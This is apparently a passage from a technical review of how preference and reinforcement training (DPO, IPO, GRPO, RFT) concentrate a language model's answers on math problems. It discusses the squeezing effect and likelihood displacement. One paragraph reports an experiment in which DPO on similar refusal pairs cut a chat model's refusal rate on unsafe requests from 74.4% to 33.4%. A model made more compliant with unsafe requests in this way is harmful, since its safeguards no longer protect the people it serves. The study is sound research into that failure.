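Rath and colleagues measured how much of a difference in answer counts was due to accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on 1,500 GSM8K questions for which between one and seven of eight initial samples were correct. One group of runs used GRPO. A second used RFT on the shortest correct solution among eight, and a third added a KL penalty to RFT to keep the model close to its starting checkpoint. Each method had three runs with different random seeds. The authors then drew 32 samples for each of 100 held-out GSM8K questions:

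| | RFT | RFT with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unique answers per question | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Change in answer entropy (nats) | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in token entropy (nats) | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Final pass@1 (%) | 57.1 | 57.4 | 63.4 |
| Final pass@8 (%) | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Final pass@32 (%) | 97.2 | 96.7 | 96.9 |

The three measures of variety rose in every RFT run and fell in every GRPO run. Missing answers did not cause the fall, because the GRPO runs had no format failures and their rate of unfinished solutions barely changed.

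However, GRPO also raised pass@1 on GSM8K by about five percentage points from the starting checkpoint, while RFT lowered it by one or two. A five-point gain means 1.6 fewer wrong samples out of 32. If three in four of those had contributed a distinct answer, the accuracy gain alone would have reduced the number of distinct answers by 1.2, close to the 1.30 observed.

They therefore examined the wrong samples separately. On average, the number of distinct wrong answers divided by the number of wrong samples was 0.758 for GRPO, compared with 0.769 and 0.768 for the two versions of RFT. This ratio still depends on the number of wrong samples, because answers repeat more often in a larger set. So they took exactly four wrong samples from each question that had at least four.

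In the 20-sample example, if the dominant answer is right, the 12 wrong samples before training contain five distinct answers and the four wrong samples after training contain two. Four samples drawn at random from the original 12 would contain only 2.9 distinct answers on average. The fair comparison is therefore 2.9 with 2, which reduces the apparent loss from 3 answers to 0.9.

With four wrong samples per question, Rath and colleagues obtained ratios of 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 and 0.892 for RFT, or about 3.5 and 3.6 distinct answers out of four. This difference of roughly 0.1 answers is far smaller than the original gap of nearly two, and they conclude that most of that gap was "accuracy passing through the metric". The remaining difference is uncertain. It rests on two runs per method, because a logging error destroyed the GSM8K samples from the first run, and the questions with at least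 four wrong samples may differ between methods.

In a separate check, the authors pooled all correct solutions to each question and calculated what fraction of their three-word sequences were distinct. The fraction was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 and 0.509 for RFT, a gap of 15%. GRPO's solutions were longer, which leaves more room for repetition, but cutting every solution to 157 words reduced the gap only to 14%. The authors regard this as their strongest evidence that GRPO narrowed the model's output, though it concerns wording and perhaps reasoning and does not measure final answers. GRPO also had about a tenth more correct solutions to pool, which the length check did not correct for. More solutions mean more repeated phrases, so part of the 15% gap may again come from accuracy.

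### Why pass@k missed the difference

At $k=1$, GRPO was 5.8 points ahead of plain RFT in a paired comparison, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 7.1. At $k=8$ and $k=32$, the authors found no reliable difference. For a question that a model answers correctly with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. If 3 of 20 samples are right, pass@k is the same whether the other 17 share one wrong answer or all differ.

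The average pass@k over a benchmark also depends on how the chance of success varies between questions. This is how RFT could score higher than DPO on pass@k in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, although their accuracy over all samples was almost equal. A loss of variety therefore affects pass@k only if it changes the chance of a correct answer on particular questions.

GSM8K also leaves little room for differences at large $k$, since every method solved about 97% of the questions within 32 samples. Rath and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, where pass@1 was 20–23% and pass@16 stayed below 67%. GRPO was ahead of RFT at $k=1$ and $k=2$, but from $k=4$ the intervals for the difference between them included zero. The test might have missed small differences, so this does not prove that the methods are equal at larger $k$.

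On these hard problems, the starting checkpoint scored higher than every trained model at every $k$. RFT scored 3 to 3.5 points below it up to $k=4$, while GRPO's shortfall was within the margin of error. GRPO scored higher than RFT because it had dropped less from the starting checkpoint, which comparing only the two trained models would not have shown.

None of the runs used DPO, so the experiment does not show how preference pairs affect the number of distinct answers. It also does not isolate the effect of training on wrong solutions. GRPO trains on them and RFT does not, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in how many correct solutions they use per question.

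## Why the preference loss keeps pushing right and wrong solutions apart

The DPO loss partly determines how preference pairs change the answer distribution. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from an objective whose optimum stays a finite distance from the reference model. That limit disappears when the same solution wins every comparison, as it always does when an answer key supplies the labels.

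### The optimum with a penalty

For a fixed reward $r$, the model $\pi^*$ that maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence changes the probability of each solution by the factor

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for question $x$ add up to 1. Suppose that a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The formula then multiplies the probability of every correct solution by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the incorrect ones alone, and rescales everything. If the reference model is right with probability $c$, the new chance of a correct answer is

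$$c^* = \frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{c\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - c}$$

For the babysitting question, $c$ is 0.40. At $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.72 and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 0.64. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000 and the chance exceeds 0.9999. At this $\beta$, even if the reference model got a question right only once in 10,000 samples, the chance of a correct answer would rise to 0.69.

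The wrong answers keep their proportions to one another. The answers 600, 6 and 14.4 started with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and at $\beta = 1$ they end with 0.178, 0.119 and 0.059. The ratio is still 3:2:1 because the same constant divides all three. A wrong answer therefore loses probability on any question that the reference model sometimes gets right, even if it was the most likely answer. If the right answer has 0.30 and one wrong answer has 0.50, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ gives them 0.54 and 0.33. If the model never reaches the right answer, every solution gets the same reward and the probabilities don't change.

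This ideal can explain concentration on right answers but not on wrong ones, so it doesn't fit the MATH results of Hwang and colleagues, where wrong answers accounted for DPO's extra concentration.

The KL penalty is also weak at the usual settings. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for $\beta$. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ produces that response 99.9999% of the time. They attribute much of the loss of variety in chat models to the KL penalty itself. With rewards of 1 and 0, however, the probability of every correct solution to a question rises by the same factor, so the optimum would preserve the variety of reasoning among them.

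### Certain labels remove the limit

DPO learns from comparisons, not from the rewards 1 and 0. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a solution with reward $r_w$ beats one with reward $r_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to winning 73% of the time. If the training labels marked the correct solution as chosen in only 73% of comparisons, the DPO loss would have its minimum at the optimum above. But the labels mark the correct solution as chosen in every comparison, and $\sigma$ approaches 1 only as the reward difference goes to infinity.

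Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, used this argument to show that DPO can overfit. When one of two responses always wins, the optimal model gives the loser zero probability, however strong the penalty. They were mainly concerned with human judgements, where one response may win every comparison only because few were collected. For example, a response that 80% of people prefer will win three comparisons out of three about half the time. In mathematics, a correct solution beats an incorrect one however many times they are compared, because the answer key always marks them the same way.

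The effect on training is easiest to follow through the gap $\Delta = \log[\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)]$, the natural logarithm of the factor by which the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio has grown since the start. The loss on one pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Delta})$, and its slope with respect to the gap is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ determines how hard a pair still pushes. At $\beta = 0.1$ it takes these values:

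| Gap (nats) | Growth of the chosen-to-rejected ratio | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, the penalised optimum has a gap of $1/\beta$, or 10 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. At that gap, the DPO weight is still more than half its initial value. The weight shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimises the loss. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fade at a smaller gap, but the loss still favours widening the gap further.

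The weight also does not depend on how likely the two solutions were initially. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the gap measures a change in relative odds. Every pair therefore starts with a gap of zero and a weight of 0.5, even if its correct solution was already a thousand times more probable than the incorrect one.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the result with three responses, A, B and C. In the data, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, with one comparison for each pair. Over 18,000 training steps, DPO moved all the probability to A at every KL penalty strength they tried. They also suggest why reinforcement learning with a separately trained reward model suffers less from this problem. In practice, the reward model never reaches the infinite rewards needed to fit a preference that is labeled as certain, so the KL penalty still has a finite reward to counterbalance.

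A more general formula leads to the same conclusion. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the chosen and rejected solutions are drawn independently from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. It shows that the model minimising the loss is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. With an answer key, correct solutions are never rejected, so $\pi_l$ is zero for correct solutions and the ratio is infinite.

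The preference loss is derived from a penalised objective but has no working penalty. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that in training on comparisons, the implied reward changes whenever the model does. At each moment, the model is the penalised optimum for the implied reward $\beta\log\rho(y)$. As the gap between right and wrong solutions grows, the difference in implied reward grows with it, whereas a checker's reward would stay at 1 or 0.

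The gaps can all keep growing only if the network can widen them at the same time. If some pairs conflict, minimizing the loss produces a compromise, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that this compromise gives more weight to the more frequent comparisons in the data. Hwang and colleagues report near-perfect reward accuracy, which suggests that their training pairs seldom conflicted.

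Raising the probability of the chosen solution can also widen the gap only so far, because no probability can exceed 1. A 100-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of about −22, so making it more likely can add at most about 22 nats to the gap. Any further increase must come from making the rejected solution less likely.

### A loss with a finite target

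Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO). It maximises the probability that the model's response wins a comparison, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. A winning probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty keeps its force even when the labels are certain. For a single pair, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

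The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\tau)$, so training narrows the gap if it grows beyond that. For a correct and an incorrect solution, this target equals the gap at the penalised optimum when $\tau = \beta/2$. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 99.3% at $\tau = 0.1$, while DPO pushes it towards 100% at any setting. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast between the two losses.

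A finite gap does not determine the whole distribution. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between two solutions but not how far either one moves from the reference. Suppose three solutions each start with a third of the probability, and the data compare only the first two, with a target gap of 1 nat. Probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33% meet the target, but so do 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only if the comparisons can cover every response the model might give. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that the optimum depends on how the compared responses were sampled. Both points matter for mathematics, where the pairs contain only a tiny fraction of the possible solutions.

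Hwang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with IPO for one epoch at $\tau = 0.01$, which sets a target gap of 50 nats, five times the gap at the penalised optimum for $\beta = 0.1$. At a gap of 50 nats, the DPO weight for that $\beta$ has fallen to about 1% of its initial value, so this version of IPO may have been hardly more restrictive than DPO. They also don't specify whether they computed the gap from summed log-probabilities, as in the formula, or from averages per token. With averages, a gap of 50 nats would be practically unreachable, and the loss would push the solutions apart throughout training.

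Higher values of $\tau$, which set smaller target gaps, lowered accuracy with both whole-solution and step-level pairs. The authors suspect that self-training needs a strong, distinct signal in favour of the chosen solution and against the rejected one. This is a real objection to a tight limit, but an imprecise one, because they report neither the higher values of $\tau$ nor the resulting accuracies. They also did not count answers in the IPO runs. A smaller gap may have kept the answers more varied while lowering accuracy, or it may have left the model undertrained.

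### How far training goes before it stops

Real training runs last a few epochs, so the gap never becomes infinite. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models the stopping point by assuming that a pair no longer has any practical effect once the slope of its loss falls below a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = \epsilon$ gives

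$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\epsilon} - 1\right)$$

for $\beta > 2\epsilon$. Below that value, the push is too weak from the start and the model barely moves. The final gap is largest when $\beta$ is about 4.6 times $\epsilon$, and it shrinks again as $\beta$ increases.

Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general preference data with plain gradient descent. The final KL divergence was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, while with $\beta$ below 0.002 the model stayed close to the reference. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW partly hide the effect. In a finite run, how far the model moves therefore depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training.

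In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) approximate each gap as a linear function of the change in the network's parameters. This turns DPO into logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Under this approximation, if some parameter change can rank every pair correctly, the direction of the update converges with continued training to the one with the largest margin for the hardest pairs, while its size grows without limit. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) states the general result that the weights in logistic regression grow without bound while their direction converges.

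In the same approximation, a larger update in an unchanged direction also concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions to new questions. Suppose a right and a wrong solution to a new question start out equally likely, and training shifts the natural logarithm of their probability ratio by 1 in favour of the wrong one. The wrong solution then has 73% of their combined probability. Doubling the update raises this share to 88%, and an update five times as large raises it to 99.3%. When the shift favours the right solution, that solution's share grows in the same way. Training after the direction has settled can therefore concentrate the answers without making the model choose the right one on more questions.

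Sasaki and Sato did not work with mathematics or count final answers, so how much this contributes in practice is unknown. They found that a minority of pairs came to dominate the updates. In two small GPT-2 models trained on 1,000 pairs of human preference data, the top 10% of pairs held about 11% of the accumulated weight early in training and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. A normal run is far shorter, but in models with seven to eight billion parameters the weight began to concentrate on a small subset of pairs within three epochs.

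### Why perfect ranking is a poor stopping signal

If early stopping has to set the limit, it needs a metric that shows when to stop. Reward accuracy is a poor choice because it measures only whether each gap is above zero. Suppose every training pair has a gap of 0.1 nats. Reward accuracy is already 100%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.688. Almost all the movement away from the reference is still to come, and reward accuracy cannot measure it.

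A pair can be ranked correctly while the model still gives the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one. If the reference model gave the wrong solution 100 times the probability of the right one, a gap of 1 nat counts as a correct ranking but leaves the wrong solution 37 times as likely. The measure also covers only two fixed solutions per pair, while the answer distribution for a new question depends on all the solutions the model might write.

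The model can also learn to rank pairs by features unrelated to mathematics. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO encourages this by treating every preference as certain. In a small chat model trained on all available pairs, the implied reward rose with both response length and GPT-4's quality rating. Training only on pairs with large gaps in implied reward weakened the link with length. An answer key removes doubt about which final answer is right, but right and wrong solutions may still differ systematically in length or layout.

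The training loss is no better a guide. Kruzhilov trained two models with different combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate and obtained nearly identical loss curves, even on held-out pairs. Yet one model's KL divergence from the reference was about three times the other's, and their win rates on a chat benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the gap $\Delta$, so halving $\beta$ and doubling the gap leaves it unchanged.

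Hwang and colleagues reported the best greedy accuracy from their DPO training. This guards against a drop in accuracy but not against concentration. The most likely token's probability can rise from 0.6 to 0.99 without changing the greedy answer, but repeated sampling will then rarely find the alternatives.

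## Where the probability taken from rejected solutions goes

Once a chosen solution is nearly as probable as it can be, the DPO loss can fall further only if the rejected solution becomes less probable. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability it loses must go to other outputs. Much of it can go to the output that was already the most likely, whether right or wrong.

### Penalising one output

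The simplest case is a single choice among a few outputs. The scores $z_i$ that enter the softmax formula are called logits. The log-probability of output $l$ is $z_l - \log\sum_j \exp(z_j)$, which rises with its own logit at the rate $1-p_l$ and falls with every other logit $z_i$ at the rate $p_i$. A training step that penalises $l$ moves each logit the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

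$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_i \quad (i \neq l)$$

Every other logit therefore rises in proportion to that output's own probability, and the most likely one rises most. The table starts from five outputs, A to E, and applies one step with $\eta = 1$:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| After penalising E | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
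| After penalising B | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After penalising A | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

When the step penalises E, the logits of A to D rise by 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.07, and that of E falls by 0.97. Before normalisation, A has a weight of $0.60 \times e^{0.60}$, or 1.09, and the five weights add up to 1.53, so A's new probability is 0.71. B's weight also grows, from 0.20 to 0.24, but the total grows faster, so B's probability falls to 0.16. A gains 0.11, although E started with only 0.03. The rest comes from B, C and D, which the step did not penalise.

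Penalising A has the opposite effect. All four alternatives gain, and the distribution spreads out. For a small step, an output $i$ other than $l$ gains probability if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws give the same output, here 0.416. When the step penalises E, only outputs with a probability above 0.386 gain, and A is the only one. When it penalises A, the threshold is negative, so every alternative gains. When it penalises B, the threshold is 0.216, so again only A gains. So when training suppresses a wrong output, its probability can go to the most likely output even if the wrong one was fairly common.

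The threshold also rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated, because two draws are then more likely to match. If any earlier stage, such as RFT, has concentrated the distribution, a later penalty is more likely to raise the probability of only the leading output.

### Why a fixed rejected solution has a growing effect

A single round of DPO uses the same rejected solutions throughout training, however unlikely they have become. In the five-output example, this amounts to penalising A again and again, even after it has stopped being the leader:

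| Steps | A (penalised) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The first two steps spread the probability, and the later ones concentrate it on B. The calculation is the same whether B is right or wrong. Probability should shift in a similar way when a model trains on solutions it sampled itself, because most of their tokens were likely when the model wrote them. Early penalties would mostly fall on the most likely tokens, and later ones on tokens that training has already made rare.

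The push on the penalised logit also grows, from 0.40 at the first step to 0.96 at the fifth. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related imbalance. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push on the logit stays bounded, however, because a very small probability barely responds to its logit. The problem at this stage is that the push continues when there is almost no probability left to remove.

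DPO weakens the push only slowly as the gap between the two solutions widens. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, call rejected responses that have become very unlikely "easy negatives". They argue that DPO doesn't reduce the influence of these responses on training enough while $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is between about 0.8 and 0.99, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means gaps of 14 to 46 nats. Their experiments were on models that describe images, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for the size of its effect in mathematics.

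How unlikely each token becomes depends on how the gap is spread across the solution. If 100 tokens share a gap of 11 nats equally, each loses only about a tenth of its probability. If the gap comes from the three or four tokens where the wrong solution makes its mistake, those tokens become very unlikely, and conditions favor concentration much more strongly.

### The squeezing effect in trained models

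In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) named this transfer of probability to the leading output the squeezing effect. They proved that when training updates only a model's final layer, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains probability. They also found that the remaining outputs lose more when the distribution is already peaked or the penalised output is already unlikely.

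They then looked for the effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two chat preference datasets and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. These included the chosen and rejected responses, rewordings of both, answers to other prompts, and scrambled text. Under prolonged DPO, almost all of these responses became less likely. The chosen response fell more slowly than the rejected one, so the gap between them kept widening, as the loss requires.

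To find where the probability had gone, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports a similar rise when the preceding text was random words, so the concentration was not confined to the contexts in the training data.

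Each top token is predicted from the chosen response's previous tokens, not from the previous top tokens, so the top tokens together may not form a response the model would write, or even a grammatical one. The measurement shows greater confidence in individual token choices, which may or may not lead to agreement among final answers.

Two further comparisons support the explanation. The tracked responses lost probability faster when more epochs of SFT came before DPO, as expected if SFT had made the distributions more peaked. In the second comparison, Ren and Sutherland first used SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so the rejected ones started DPO with a higher probability. The other responses then lost probability more slowly, and the top-token sequence initially lost probability instead of gaining it.

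The rejected responses in these experiments came from fixed datasets, and many were unlikely under the model from the start. Hwang and colleagues used rejected solutions from a closely related checkpoint, which should have made the effect weaker at first. Ren and Sutherland did not track DPO with continually refreshed responses, because results on a fixed set of probes are hard to interpret when the training responses keep changing.

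### How the chosen solution changes the calculation

DPO raises the chosen solution whenever it penalises the rejected one, and for a single choice this cancels the squeezing effect exactly. Raising output $w$ increases its logit by $\eta(1-p_w)$ and lowers the logit of every other output $i$ by $\eta p_i$. Combined with the changes from penalising $l$, this raises the chosen logit by $\eta$, lowers the rejected one by $\eta$, and leaves all the others unchanged.

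If B is chosen and E is rejected in the five-output example, the probabilities of A through E after one step are 0.45, 0.41, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.01. The leading output, A, loses probability to B, and A, C and D stay in the same proportions to one another.

The updates cancel only where the preceding text is the same. Suppose two solutions to the babysitting question both begin with the pay of $12 an hour, but one then converts 50 minutes into 5/6 of an hour and the other into 0.5. The two updates offset each other at the point where the solutions differ. After that, the solutions' tokens follow different text, so the penalties on the wrong solution's later lines have no direct counterpart in the right one.

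Ren tested whether the effect could build up over a sequence. In a small simulation with 16 possible tokens, the next token depended only on the one before it, and the training sequences were random. Training on positive sequences alone flattened the distributions. Training on positive and negative sequences of equal length and strength made them more peaked, although a single paired update with the same context would have cancelled out. Pairing therefore doesn't guarantee protection, but random tokens lack the structure of a mathematical solution, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how much cancellation to expect in real solutions.

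### When the chosen solution loses probability too

In real DPO runs, the chosen output often doesn't gain probability, although the single-choice calculation predicts that it always will. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. This can happen as long as the log-probability of the rejected responses falls further.

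"Unintentional Unalignment" reproduces likelihood displacement, a fall in the preferred response's probability during training, with one prompt and one-token responses. When OLMo-1B, a small model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mainly to variants of "yes" with different capitals or spacing. The paper calls displacement benign when equally good responses gain probability, and catastrophic when much worse ones do.

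The cause is that a network computes every logit from the same hidden vector $h$, a list of numbers representing the preceding text. Each token $v$ has a vector $W_v$, and its logit is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$, so changing $h$ changes all the logits together. Gradient descent on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, where $w$ is the chosen token and $l$ the rejected one. If these tokens have similar vectors, most of what they share cancels in this difference, and what remains may increase the logit of a third token.

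In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (2, 2) and "Yes" is (−2, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, −1). Adding this to $h$ changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +1. If the three started with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, they end with 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never" than before, but the most likely answer is "Yes".

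For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure that they call the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. In a test of this prediction, general chat preference pairs were sorted by score, and models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs. The chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance did not predict the fall, so Hwang and colleagues' rule of pairing solutions by greatest edit distance may have done little to prevent displacement.

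DPO can also shift probability to unwanted responses when the pairs are sampled from the model being trained. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained the model with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training contrasted two similar texts and shifted probability to compliant responses.

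Pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores, which indicate lower risk. Mathematics pairs resemble these in that one solution is right and the other wrong. But the two solutions can also share most of their text and differ in one number, which would make their hidden vectors similar. Without scores for mathematics pairs, it is unclear whether the difference in correctness or the shared text matters more.

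### Reinforcement learning on wrong samples alone

If penalties on wrong outputs always narrowed a model's distribution, training on nothing else should be the worst case. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, sampling eight fresh solutions per problem at temperature 1.0. One run learned only from correct samples, another only from wrong ones. They then drew 256 solutions to each test problem at temperature 0.6:

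| Training on MATH | pass@1 (%) | pass@8 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Correct samples only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong samples only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

Training on wrong samples raised single-sample accuracy by 12.5 points without lowering pass@256. It also kept the model's entropy on the test problems close to that of the base model, while training on correct samples lowered it quickly and GRPO fell in between. The study did not count final answers. The results show that the model could still reach correct answers, but they don't show that its wrong answers stayed varied, because pass@k does not depend on whether the wrong samples agree.

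Fresh sampling could reconcile this with the squeezing effect, because the penalties are then proportional to the model's current probabilities. Suppose that only B is right in the original five-output example. If a fixed total penalty is divided among the wrong outputs in proportion to their probabilities, A falls from 0.60 to 0.54, B rises to 0.26, and the other three barely change. If the same penalty is divided equally, A rises to 0.67 and B falls to 0.19, even though A is wrong and is penalized too. The second pattern can occur when researchers remove duplicates from the rejected solutions, or when the model has changed since it wrote them.

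In the derivation by Zhu and colleagues, the update from each sampled token is multiplied by the token's own probability, so a rare wrong token gets only a small penalty. The loss they trained with uses the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and the gradient of that ratio initially lacks this factor. Rare tokens still receive little total penalty because they seldom appear in fresh samples.

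Zhu and colleagues used fresh samples, but they also clipped the probability ratio, which DPO does not do. Once a wrong token's probability has fallen 20% below its value at sampling, the loss stops pushing it down. Training can push it down again only if the token appears in a new batch. Clipping may therefore account for part of the apparent effect of fresh samples.

Correct-only and wrong-only training have identical gradients when averaged over all possible samples. Every solution is either right or wrong, so lowering the total probability of the wrong ones is the same as raising the total probability of the right ones. The different results must come from practical details of training, such as the small number of samples, several updates on the same batch, and clipping.

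One likely source of the difference is questions the model has nearly mastered. On these, wrong-only training has almost nothing to penalise and stops, as Zhu and colleagues point out, while correct-only training keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions it samples. The experiment is therefore partly evidence about the harm from reinforcing correct samples, and less direct evidence that penalties are harmless.

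Training on fresh wrong samples can also limit how much the probability of the correct ones rises. Ren describes a test on 40 MATH questions in which the model sampled eight solutions to each and then received one enlarged GRPO update. On most questions, the probability of the correct samples rose more when the update ignored the wrong samples than when it included them. Including the wrong samples therefore slows learning from the sampled correct solutions, but it may also help keep other solutions available.

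Wrong samples that are still plausible under the model also seem to be more informative. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions influenced training more than other wrong answers did. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Both papers study how well a model learns, but neither shows that plausible wrong samples keep its answers varied.

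Training only on wrong solutions also has limits. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. They also worked mainly with Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics. A direct test of whether fresh solutions matter would train a model twice with the same loss, once on a fixed set of wrong solutions and once on new ones for each update, and count the final answers after each run.

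### From tokens to final answers

The calculations above treat each output separately, but many whole solutions share a final answer, so penalising one can raise the total probability of its answer. Suppose the five outputs are complete solutions to the babysitting question. A and E end in 600, B and C end in 10, the correct answer, and D ends in 6. Before training, 600 has a total probability of 0.63 and 10 has 0.30. Penalising E, a rare solution that ends in 600, raises the probability of 600 to 0.72 and lowers that of 10 to 0.23.

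If A had ended in 10 instead, the same step would have made the correct answer more likely. If all five solutions had ended in 10, the step would have narrowed the range of reasoning but left the answer distribution unchanged. So the squeezing effect alone does not determine whether final answers become more concentrated.

Likelihood displacement is just as hard to apply to final answers, because a chosen solution can become less likely while its answer becomes more likely, or the reverse. Any single long solution is so improbable that removing it would hardly change the probability of its answer. The change in that probability depends on how the update affects the enormous number of other solutions with the same answer, most of which are absent from the training data.

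If training keeps raising the probability of the most likely token at each step of the model's own solutions, random samples will increasingly follow the solution that greedy decoding would produce and end in its answer. On questions where that answer is wrong, it will take a larger share of the samples. This could explain the extra concentration on wrong answers that Hwang and colleagues' MATH results imply for DPO.

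If the squeezing effect explains the concentration, the starting checkpoint's greedy answer should gain share during DPO on new questions where that answer is wrong, and gain it faster once the rejected solutions have become unlikely. If the share went mostly to other answers, the squeezing effect would be a poor explanation. Testing this requires saved checkpoints from the DPO run, the probabilities of the rejected solutions at each one, and repeated samples on the same questions.

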